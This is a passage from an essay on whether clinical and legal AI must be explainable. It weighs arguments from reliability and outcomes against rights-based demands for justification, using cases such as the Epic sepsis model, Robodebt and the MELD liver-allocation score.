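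The example gives the patient someone to question, which helps her contest the diagnosis, but it leaves out how to get a second reading of the scan. It also covers only patients who are diagnosed with cancer. If the software misses a tumour, the patient may hear only that her scan is clear, so she has little reason to ask for an explanation even though she may need one more than anyone.

ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* is still available but may not remain the main reference for long. ICO's *The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. A notice on the guidance placed it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and more recent copies carry a note that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. ICO consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decisions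 between March and May 2026 (ICO, 2026). In that draft, ICO tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms", as Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports.

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* forecast that the code would arrive before the end of the year, and Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) was still previewing it in November.

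### Advice that people can't act on

Counterfactual explanations can show people how to get a different result, but their usefulness depends on how easily the person can make the required change. Suppose a lender refuses two applicants and truthfully tells each that £3,000 more in savings would have changed the decision. One can save £500 a month and reapply in six months, while the other can save £50 a month and would need five years. If the lender retrains its model before they reapply, the advice may be out of date for both.

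A developer can make the search program skip factors such as age and suggest only changes that the person could make. This improves the advice but can hide the reason they most need to know. For example, if a system gives a patient low priority mainly because of her disability, a letter that mentions only her missed appointments may be true and practical, but it leaves out her best ground for complaint. An organisation may therefore have to give two explanations, one covering the main reasons and one offering advice.

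None of the juries or surveys tracked whether people who received such advice took it, or then got a better result. In health care, researchers would also have to check whether the patient's health improved along with her score.

Explanations also help some people more than others because of how organisations write and deliver them. In the National Voices workshops, people with a learning disability asked for plain language and simple consent processes, which they connected with being able to make their own choices. Unpaid carers worried about people with limited digital access. An explanation in an app wouldn't reach some of those people, and an accurate letter in English is little help to a patient who reads only Bengali. A doctor can check understanding by asking patients to repeat the explanation in their own words, which an automated letter can't do.

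Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" for the equal ability of all groups to understand and act on explanations. They report that no existing metric measures how accessible explanations are to different groups, although earlier research found that explanations tend to be of lower quality for demographic minorities. Their own mathematical definition of a fair explanation requires this:

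> P(explanation | relevant facts, group a) = P(explanation | relevant facts, group b)

The equation requires that people who are alike in every relevant respect have the same chance of receiving any given explanation, whichever group they belong to. It would rule out a model whose explanations cite debts as a weakness for one group and income as a strength for another when their finances are the same. But a hospital that sent every patient the same unreadable letter would also satisfy the equation. Popoola and Sheppard accept that equal explanations aren't enough for epistemic fairness, so a hospital would also have to test its letters on the patients who are most likely to struggle with them.

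## The argument that proven reliability is enough

Some philosophers argue that a hospital should choose an AI system by its tested results, even if nobody can explain how the system works. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published the best-known version of the argument in 2019. It runs roughly like this:

1. Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain.
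2. Careful testing justifies those treatments, and AI systems can go through careful testing too.
3. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because people can explain it, some patients will get a worse diagnosis or treatment.
4. A hospital that has to choose between accuracy and explainability should therefore put accuracy first.

London's examples of unexplained treatments include aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and after half a century of use nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote both examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, though they disagree with his conclusion. London also describes cases in which a plausible explanation did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue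 as possible would stop the cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance that other benefits to patients make up for their extra mistakes. The argument applies only to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. Engineers understand why a bridge stands up, so it is reasonable to expect them to explain it.

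He wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks on which developers have tested it, and he wants trials that compare it with usual care and measure patient outcomes. For the same reason, he argues that the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose, deciding whom to send home. That seems correct, but a trial of that use would have meant sending some asthma patients home. The researchers who could read their model found the danger in old records, before it hurt anyone.

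### Computational reliabilism

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that good results justify believing an output that nobody can explain. Their argument builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. For example, people can trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable.

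A run of good results could be luck, so the theory needs a way to tell luck from reliability. It rests on this comparison:

> P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | the earlier ones were luck)

Four kinds of evidence count towards reliability. Developers check the program against problems with known solutions and against experimental data. They test whether its results reflect core features of the model or only a quirk of how they built it. They review which past implementations succeeded and which failed. Experts judge whether the method and its results make sense.

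"Reliable" therefore means much more than "accurate in a test". Buijsman's example is a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test set, it would count as unreliable, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

This broad meaning makes the theory more plausible, but it also brings back some of the demand for explanations. Everyone can see that the criminality system uses faces, but if a model takes a thousand inputs from a hospital record, an expert can't judge whether it relies on sensible ones until someone identifies which it relies on.

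Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. They add "transparency" (methods that reveal a model's inner workings) to the list of evidence, and at one point call it necessary for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the theory doesn't require transparency.

Durán and Jongsma argue that using a second program to explain an opaque one doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor then has to trust the second program, which is opaque too. This is a good objection to post hoc methods such as heat maps, but it has much less force against a short points-based score, where the doctor reads the model itself.

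They also claim less than London does. They think a doctor is justified in believing a reliable system's output, but that reliability alone doesn't justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once for safety, while another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both can accept the prediction, but its accuracy isn't enough to determine which of them is right.

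Véliz and colleagues reply that belief and action are not always easy to separate. A system that recommends a course of chemotherapy may already contain a judgement about how much pain is worth a longer life, and if the system is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find that judgement and question it. Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems rank several treatments instead of naming one, and include information about risks and side effects. That would help the patient choose, although the ranking could contain the same hidden judgement.

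### Finding bias from outcomes alone

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified belief or the prevention of discrimination. If they treat it as the goal, they may overlook other ways to get what they want. She also doubts that an account of a model's workings would give reasons for its output. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, repeats her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons fired.

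According to Buijsman, Krishnan holds that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify discriminatory bias, and that developers can reduce it with techniques that don't require an explainable model.

The cost-based hospital risk score is good evidence for the argument that proven reliability is enough, since Obermeyer and colleagues exposed its racial gap by comparing patients' scores with their health. *Machine learning in medicine* objects that the audit took large, detailed datasets and some creativity, and would have been noticeably easier if they could have seen the algorithm's reasoning.

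It might have been a little easier, but the main fault was the decision to predict costs, and the vendor could have disclosed that decision in one sentence. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses a racially biased health care algorithm to argue that some outputs need a "socio-structural" explanation, one that refers to the society around the model. A perfect account of the risk score model would show that low past costs produce a low score, but not why Black patients who were just as ill had cost less.

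Still, auditors who check outcomes will find a bias only if they choose the right outcome. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have passed it. The researchers found the problem because they also had records of how ill the patients were, which many buyers of such software would not have.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure "unjustified" disparities, such as when a hiring process favours one group over similarly qualified members of another. The method works whether a person or an algorithm makes the decisions. But someone has to decide what counts as similarly qualified, just as Obermeyer and colleagues had to decide that health mattered more than cost.

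Unequal error rates are also hard to detect in small groups. Suppose a tool misses 10 percent of sick patients in general but 20 percent of those with a certain disability. If a hospital has 30 sick patients with that disability, the tool would miss 6 of them on average, compared with 3 for a fair tool. But a fair tool would miss 6 or more about 7 percent of the time by chance, so the hospital couldn't be confident that anything was wrong. It would need to pool its data with other hospitals or find other evidence, which an explanation of the model might provide.

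### Paracetamol and what drug trials supply

Defenders of opaque AI often mention paracetamol, which was widely used for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, according to work that Hatherley and colleagues cite. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes a paper that lists paracetamol (as acetaminophen) among drugs that doctors regularly prescribe without a full account of how they work.

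The comparison with drugs is partly fair, but it depends on how drug trials work. Researchers randomly give some patients in pain the drug and others a dummy pill, then count how many in each group feel better. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from the drug and chance, so researchers can conclude that the drug works without knowing why. They also measure pain relief, which is what the patients want.

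Developers often test an AI system by running it on stored records and comparing its answers with doctors' earlier diagnoses. This does not show whether patients do better when doctors have the system, just as a change in a blood test does not show whether a drug helps patients. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a tool that leads surgeons to remove tumours that would never have caused any harm. Each patient survives, so each operation looks like a success, and only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment.

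A tablet is also the same in every hospital, whereas a model's performance depends on local equipment, records and patients. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting produced many images that the model couldn't grade.

The Epic sepsis model is a more serious case, because hundreds of US hospitals were using it. Epic, which makes health record software, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. An outside test by University of Michigan researchers, published in 2021, found an AUC of 0.63 across about 38,000 hospital stays. The model raised an alarm in 18 percent of the stays but missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the model among cases for studying gaps in responsibility for validating, monitoring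 and correcting clinical AI.

I don't think London would be troubled by this case.

The outside test exposed the fault without anyone explaining the model, and he thinks hospitals should find such faults this way. The case undermines trust in a maker's own figures, and a hospital that installs a system based on those figures can't claim proven reliability.

A reliable system can also become unreliable over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may start to overdiagnose patients with that postcode. They add that the mechanism of aspirin, a relative of paracetamol, stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Hospitals would therefore have to keep testing the system for as long as they use it.

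Critics say that explanations would help people anticipate such failures. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity as a problem partly because it can prevent a model from working reliably in new settings. Blackman and Veerapen reply that the quality of the training data matters more, and that a doctor can compare her patient's age and ethnicity with those data even if the model is a black box. But that comparison can only reveal differences that somebody recorded, so the hospital in Thailand would have had no warning from it unless the developers had described the lighting.

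Paracetamol is also a slightly awkward example for London's side because doctors know how an overdose does harm, even though they are still unsure how the drug relieves pain. In an overdose, the liver turns some of the drug into a toxic substance faster than it can clear that substance. That knowledge led to the antidote. The equivalent for an AI system would be to understand how it fails, even if nobody could explain its successes.

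### The charge of a double standard

London compares unexplainable AI systems to doctors as well as drugs. An experienced doctor often judges that a patient "looks ill" without being able to say how she knows. According to research quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If hospitals accept doctors' judgments without a reliable explanation, the argument goes, rejecting software for lacking one is a double standard.

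*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviews the debate over AI systems that support clinical decisions and describes several replies to this argument. Some critics think test results for AI are more likely to be misleading than those for drugs. Others point out that a doctor, unlike an opaque system, can offer information that helps her colleagues decide.

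Suppose a doctor decides that a patient with chest pain doesn't need a scan. A colleague can ask whether she knew that the patient had a blood clot two years ago, and whether that changes her mind. Her answer may not reveal what caused her first decision, but it gives the colleague something to check and may lead to a better decision. Buijsman similarly argues that people's explanations are imperfect, but others can still judge whether the reasons are good.

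A developer can also question software, by adding the blood clot to the record and running the model again to see whether the output changes. Nobody can do this properly with a doctor, because she remembers her first answer. Kim and Eisler argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that when a human gatekeeper treats groups differently, it is nearly impossible to isolate the cause, whereas an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and its biases can be measured under controlled conditions. Language models can also answer questions in words, but experiments suggest that the reasons they state often have little effect on their answers.

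An algorithm is easier to test for bias than a doctor, but a doctor is better able to give reasons and take in a new fact, so neither is more opaque in every respect. Demanding a complete account of how an AI system reached its output is a double standard, because no doctor could give one for her own decisions. It is not a double standard to make the more modest demand that someone be able to defend the decision with reasons that other people can check.

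Several philosophers in Freyer and colleagues' review take a position between requiring full explanations and accepting reliability alone. Ploug and Holm ask for enough information to contest a diagnosis, covering the system's use of data, possible biases, performance and role in the decision. Kempt and Nagel suggest that a second doctor should give an opinion when a doctor and an opaque system disagree.

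### Accuracy of the model and accuracy of the decision

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only results matter, but argues that results often favour explainability because an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. A clinician usually decides how to act on the model's output, and experiments show that people often reject good advice and accept bad advice. Hatherley and colleagues had already made a similar reply to London, adding that a preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice.

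In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 50 patients with a dangerous infection and is choosing between two tools. As a simplification, clinicians treat only the patients the chosen tool flags.

| | Opaque tool | Readable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Share of correct alarms that clinicians act on | 80% | 90% |
| Sick patients treated, on average | 36.8 | 39.6 |

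The opaque tool is more accurate, but the hospital treats nearly three more sick patients when it uses the readable one. At these response rates, the hospital would treat more sick patients with the opaque tool only if that tool flagged all 50.

But the result depends heavily on the response rates. It reverses if clinicians act on more than about 86 percent of the opaque tool's correct alarms, which they might do after a year of seeing it proved right, or if they act on fewer than about 84 percent of the readable tool's correct alarms. If the hospital started treatment automatically, the opaque tool would do better, 46 to 44.

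False alarms matter too. Suppose each tool also flags 100 healthy people, and clinicians treat them at the same rates as the patients it flags correctly. The readable tool then leads to 90 unnecessary treatments and the opaque one to 80. Whether 10 more unnecessary treatments are worth 2.8 more necessary ones depends on how dangerous the infection and the treatment are.

There is no general reason to expect the response rates to differ by ten percentage points. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, but experiments on clinicians have given mixed results. Buijsman's argument shows that a hospital has to measure decisions as well as models, but it doesn't show which tool would do better.

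Hatherley and colleagues suggest that one reason response rates might differ is that clinicians may refuse to use a system they don't understand. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas that they would examine themselves, and one said it didn't have to be very accurate. If enough clinicians avoid black boxes, developers have a reason to build readable systems, even if the clinicians are wrong to avoid them.

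Buijsman adds that decisions can improve over time if people can correct mistakes. Explanations would let patients challenge the reasoning behind a decision and might help developers make more precise repairs. He admits that better repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers have few ways to change a neural network's behaviour beyond retraining it.

His reply is most convincing when two tools are almost equally accurate. It is weaker when the alternative to an opaque system is a doctor who is wrong far more often. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

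| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The system's lead is 47 points, so even clumsy use of it could help. A physician who tossed a coin on each hard case to decide whether to give her own answer or the system's would be right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent alone. She would lose the whole benefit only if she rejected the system's advice nearly always, or mainly when it was right.

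The cases were simulated, so the study doesn't measure patient outcomes. It also compares the system with physicians, not with a more explainable system, so it can't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by requiring explainability. But its results make it harder to justify refusing to use an opaque system where no explainable one performs nearly as well.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results after allowing for all these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against it. He doubts that this will happen easily when clinicians must either follow or overrule an output, and he prefers to give AI a different role. In one project, a system suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI.

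### How the literature divides

Freyer and colleagues found 44 peer-reviewed papers from 2016 to 2024 that took a position on whether clinical AI must be explainable to be ethically acceptable. Of these, 27 argued against a general requirement and 17 argued for one. Ten of the 27 argued that the need for explanations depends on the circumstances, such as the risk to the patient or the lack of any alternative. Three of the 17 called for models that are interpretable by design, citing a lack of trust in post hoc methods.

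The majority is less clear than it looks. Durán's paper with Jongsma counts against a requirement, while a paper he wrote alone in the same year counts in favour. The review also places a 2023 paper by Chan among the opponents, because Chan accepts that a large benefit can outweigh a lack of explainability. But Buijsman quotes Chan as saying in the same paper that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis. Both readings seem fair, since someone can think explanations matter a great deal and still accept an opaque system when nothing else works.

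The search also had limits. One person screened the papers, which the reviewers say can miss up to 13 percent of the relevant ones, and they excluded empirical surveys and anything not in English. Blackman and Veerapen's separate review of 34 publications found no consensus and no trend over time. They complain that many arguments for explainability treat using an opaque system as letting it decide alone.

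*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* attributes the deadlock partly to a lack of empirical data and recommends examining particular uses instead of medical AI in general. London and Buijsman could both accept that, since each bases his argument on what happens to patients. Other philosophers think a patient may be owed reasons even when an explanation would not improve her treatment, and more data on outcomes would not settle their disagreement with London.

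## The rights-based case for justification

Most people would probably call a court unjust if it never told defendants the charges or let them speak, even if it convicted every guilty defendant and acquitted every innocent one. Buijsman cites work by Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that defendants should have the chance to present evidence even when the court would reach the right result without it. Several philosophers similarly think that a hospital or agency that uses high-impact AI can owe someone reasons even for a correct decision, because it has power over her and she has to live with the result.

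### Planning and objecting

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify underperforming schoolteachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs because of its scores couldn't find anyone to explain why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) discusses the complaint of Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who asked how anyone who couldn't explain a measure could justify judging people by it.

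Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. Such a limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". People need to have a say in the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The interest is strongest where some people have authority over others and nobody can realistically opt out, as with courts, welfare agencies and much of the job market.

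To object to a rule, or to a decision made under it, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. They also need to know what people generally have to do to satisfy the rule so that they can plan. For example, a lender might say that it looks for applicants who are likely to repay, and that people who cut their debts relative to their income are more likely to repay. Vredenburgh thinks explanations this general are usually enough, and they don't require an account of how the model calculated one applicant's score.

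Her best evidence is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people notices demanding that they repay welfare benefits. The software took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. The software would treat her as earning $1,000 every fortnight and calculate that she had claimed too much. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their notices were wrong without knowing anything more about how the software had handled their cases.

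Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of unfairness could replace an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence wouldn't have known that it pointed to discrimination, so Vredenburgh concludes that they need the employer's reasons for using the test. That seems right, but the case also suggests that a good lawyer can sometimes identify grounds for a complaint without those reasons.

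She anticipates the objection that explanations are either too simple to be useful or too complicated to understand, and that tailoring them to each person would cost too much. She would require only high-level rules, and give people free access to experts, such as caseworkers, who can help them apply the rules to their own situation. This works well for a bureaucracy. For a neural network, it would require computer scientists to extract rules that are roughly true of the model, which she describes as both possible and cheap. Research on LIME, SHAP and similar methods gives much less reason for confidence.

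Her argument doesn't depend on the techniques working, because she is willing to rule out some opaque systems. If a high-stakes decision harms people or denies them something they are entitled to, she thinks they must be able to learn how to comply with the rules. For benefits such as jobs, vaguer explanations may be acceptable as long as they leave everyone equally well placed to compete.

In health care, the argument that explanations help people plan is often weak. A patient can't do much to qualify for a liver transplant, for example, and shouldn't be encouraged to try. But the argument that explanations help people object to decisions applies fully, since a mistake in her record could lead to her death.

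### Power that the public can check

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* starts from the power AI gives the people who control it. In the past, nobody could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. The head of the company that sells the COMPAS risk score can now influence them by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

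Lazar argues that people with such power must do more than use it for good ends. They must also follow proper procedures, with clear limits, consistent rules and ways for people to challenge them, and they must have the right to exercise the power. He argues that neither condition can be met in secret. In his example, a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 residents as litter constables, notifies only the people chosen and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish, you can't tell whether he is a constable, and Lazar doubts that he has any authority over you.

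Organisations therefore owe explanations mainly to the political community, not only to the person affected. They must show a reasonably competent citizen which rules the system applies, what data it relies on, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse a result, and who authorised its use. An account of the whole system will often be enough. If publishing the details would let people game the system, the organisation can explain them in confidence to the public's representatives.

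Lazar's argument therefore requires less than Vredenburgh's in one respect, because nobody has to explain each decision as a matter of course. Buijsman points out that people who know only a system's goals, error rates and biases can protest against its use, but will still struggle to challenge a mistake in their own case.

Lazar also replies to London's preference for an unexplained treatment that works better. He compares it to accepting a wise and kindly dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow. He concedes that medicine can be different where randomised trials can test the system, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and patients and doctors want the same thing. This concession applies to much of diagnosis but to much less of rationing, where a hospital may want to save money and a patient wants the treatment.

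### Sharing out scarce livers

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, make the procedural argument about allocating scarce medical resources. They accept that accuracy matters for justice, since a badly matched organ may fail or outlast its recipient. But they also think that fair procedure requires accountability, transparency and avoiding bias, and that an unexplainable algorithm threatens all three.

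Most countries have ranked patients waiting for a liver by how soon they are likely to die without one, using a score called MELD. Its original formula needs only three blood test results:

> MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and bilirubin and creatinine are measured in milligrams per decilitre. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 23. If her true creatinine is 3, anyone with a calculator can work out that the error lowered her score by almost 7 points.

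MELD doesn't use donor data, so it can't predict how long a particular liver will last in a particular patient. The United Kingdom's Transplant Benefit System uses 28 variables, 7 from the donor and 21 from the recipient. It is harder to follow than MELD, but experts can still work out how much each variable counts. Researchers have since trained neural networks that predict transplant results more accurately, but nobody can say how much each variable counts in them. Even if developers leave out a patient's ethnicity, job and address, a combination of clinical variables may stand in for them.

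A patient whom such a network ranks last may die, and Rueda and colleagues think she could reasonably demand to know why it ranked her there. The argument is strong, but it doesn't show that the hospital should return to MELD. If the network saved 20 more lives a year, the patients it saved could object to a fairer-looking procedure that would have let them die. Rueda and colleagues call explainability indispensable to fair procedure, but they accept that hospitals may sometimes be justified in using a highly accurate system without it. In practice, they treat explainability as very important but not as a requirement that overrides all other considerations.

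### The case against a right to an explanation

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases no such right exists. They consider several versions, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained and a right to a higher-level account of a whole automated system. They argue that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at getting people what they need. They also think supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy.

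The objection that the right is superfluous has some force, since someone who hasn't seen the score can decide the case afresh and correct a mistake without any explanation. But the objection doesn't answer Lazar's argument, because the public still wouldn't know what rule the agency had been applying to everyone else.

The impossibility objection is weaker, because organisations choose their tools. An agency that can't explain one system can often use another, just as an American lender that can't give specific reasons for refusing credit has to change its model. The objection succeeds only where no explainable system performs nearly as well. In that case, requiring an explainable system would leave other patients worse off, and the right may fail Vredenburgh's own condition that nobody could reasonably reject it.

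Vredenburgh can answer the complaint about singling out automation, since her argument applies to opaque bureaucracies as much as to algorithms.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Yet even if this happened in only one of every 10,000 decisions, an agency that made two million decisions a year would wrong 200 people in this way, and nobody could identify them in advance. This is a reason to let people request explanations, but not to send them to everyone automatically.

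Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Outcomes can show that a system treats a group badly, as they did for the hospital risk score, but they are much less useful to one person who thinks the system is wrong about her.

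Together, these objections make a good case against a general right to know how a model reached its output, but they are much weaker against the idea that an organisation owes people reasons for what it does to them.

### What moved the decider and what makes the decision right

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on them. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who fears that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result, which saves him a trip to the doctor. This motivating reason explains his behaviour but doesn't justify it, because he could have had a test without putting other patients at risk.

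A model has no motives, so the nearest equivalent to a motivating reason is whatever in its calculation produced the output. Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide this kind of reason but don't. These methods don't provide normative reasons either, since a list of influential inputs isn't a moral argument. People can give normative reasons for using a system, or for a decision, without knowing how the system works internally.

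Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court. The appeal judges ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and don't try to discover what she was really thinking. They may suspect that a former prosecutor sympathises with the police, but they still review the reasons she gave.

### Predicting death and allocating organs

Babic and colleagues apply the distinction to two cases, both loosely based on real algorithms. In one, a black box predicts when individual patients will die. Researchers at Stanford built such a neural network for palliative care. It used health records to predict whether patients would die within 3 to 12 months. Whether a doctor should tell a patient that she probably has six months left depends on how the news would affect her life and on respect for her dignity and autonomy, so explaining the network's calculations wouldn't settle the question.

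In the other case, a black-box model allocates donated organs. The main moral question is whether the resulting distribution is acceptable, and again, explaining the model can't settle that. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair algorithm that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Nobody should trust this algorithm, even though everyone could understand it.

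They conclude that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and its use is justifiable, meaning that someone can give an acceptable ethical defence of how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They want people, not software, to write these defences, and they think the person affected has a right to a justification rather than an explanation. The claim to a justification is strongest where decisions involve scarce resources. For less serious decisions, people might have to apply for a justification, and for high-frequency financial trading nobody needs to justify each prediction.

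The kidney example shows that a system can fail this standard as well as meet it. A queue contains 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health apart from needing a kidney, and 50 White patients in their fifties, all in poor health. The algorithm puts the White patients in the first 50 places. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. It is hard to think of an acceptable defence of this ranking, and we can see that without inspecting how the model works.

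Babic and colleagues consider the possible defence that a random draw produced the order. They don't decide whether a fair process could excuse such a result, and suspect that the answer depends on context. But a random draw would put all 50 White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts. The order is therefore overwhelming evidence that something other than chance produced it, so judging the queue by its result differs less from judging it by its process than it first appears.

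A policy's results may also undermine its justification. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. If the White patients are sicker, the policy may still be justified. If doctors are missing signs of illness in Black patients, the hospital isn't treating the sickest first, and its own reason for the policy counts against it.

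### Explaining the decision instead of the decider

The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the demand for explanations is misdirected. According to Babic and colleagues, he holds that the decision needs explaining, not the doctor or algorithm that made it. Rueda and colleagues add that Robbins, like London, doesn't think every medical decision needs an explanation.

Another problem he identified is that people must know which considerations are acceptable to judge whether an algorithm relied on them, and if they know that, he argues, they don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that people can agree on the considerations without knowing how to weigh them. For example, a law school might decide to use only college grades and an admissions test, and let software find the combination that best identifies talented students.

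The reply is correct, but a model with two inputs hardly needs to be a black box. Robbins's catch is still a problem for a model with thousands of inputs, because nobody will have decided which of them, in which combinations, are acceptable grounds for refusing someone.

Górski develops a similar view for lending in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) and how they defend it (the context of justification). He argues that technical explanations of credit models cover only discovery, much as an account of a judge's mood would.

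A proper justification sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connects them by an argument. A bank might write, "You have €400 left each month after your regular expenses, the repayments would be €450, and we don't lend to people who can't cover the repayments from their income." The applicant can dispute the €400, point to a pay rise or challenge the rule. She could do none of this if the bank told her only that income has a weight of 50 percent in the model, and income may not even have been the decisive factor in her case.

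Górski compares the bank to a court that relies on an expert witness. Polish judges rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they can't justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided it. Some Dutch authorities did roughly that in the childcare benefits scandal, when officials relied on the computer's result without insight into how it was reached. The opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families.

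The duty to justify gives applicants real protection if the bank must approve a loan whenever its staff can't find a good argument for the model's rejection, but almost none if staff can keep looking until they find an argument that sounds plausible. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications, with a layer of expert rules to keep them accurate, whereas Babic and colleagues think people should do the moral reasoning. A program that can write a fluent defence of any result makes it more likely that the bank will justify rejections with arguments that only sound plausible.

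### What human rights law requires

Human rights law already has a test for justifications. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a public authority that interferes with it must justify doing so. Courts ask whether the law authorises the interference, whether it serves a legitimate aim such as the country's economic well-being, whether it is necessary for that aim, and whether the benefit is proportionate to the harm. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar test.

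A public agency that uses an opaque model to set disabled people's hours of home care, for example, would need a law that permits this and sets limits. Dividing a fixed budget according to need would be a legitimate aim. Necessity would be harder to show, because if an interpretable model performed about as well, the agency probably wouldn't need the opaque one. To show proportionality, the agency would have to know how often the model wrongly cuts someone's care and how quickly those mistakes are corrected.

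The agency can answer these questions without a complete explanation of the model, but it has to support its answers with evidence that a court can examine. Lazar objects to "mere justification" because good reasons for a decision don't show that the right people made it in the right way. The test meets part of this objection by asking for a legal basis, which raises the question of authority. Its main limitation is that the Convention binds governments directly, but private companies only through the laws that governments pass.

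### The SyRI judgment

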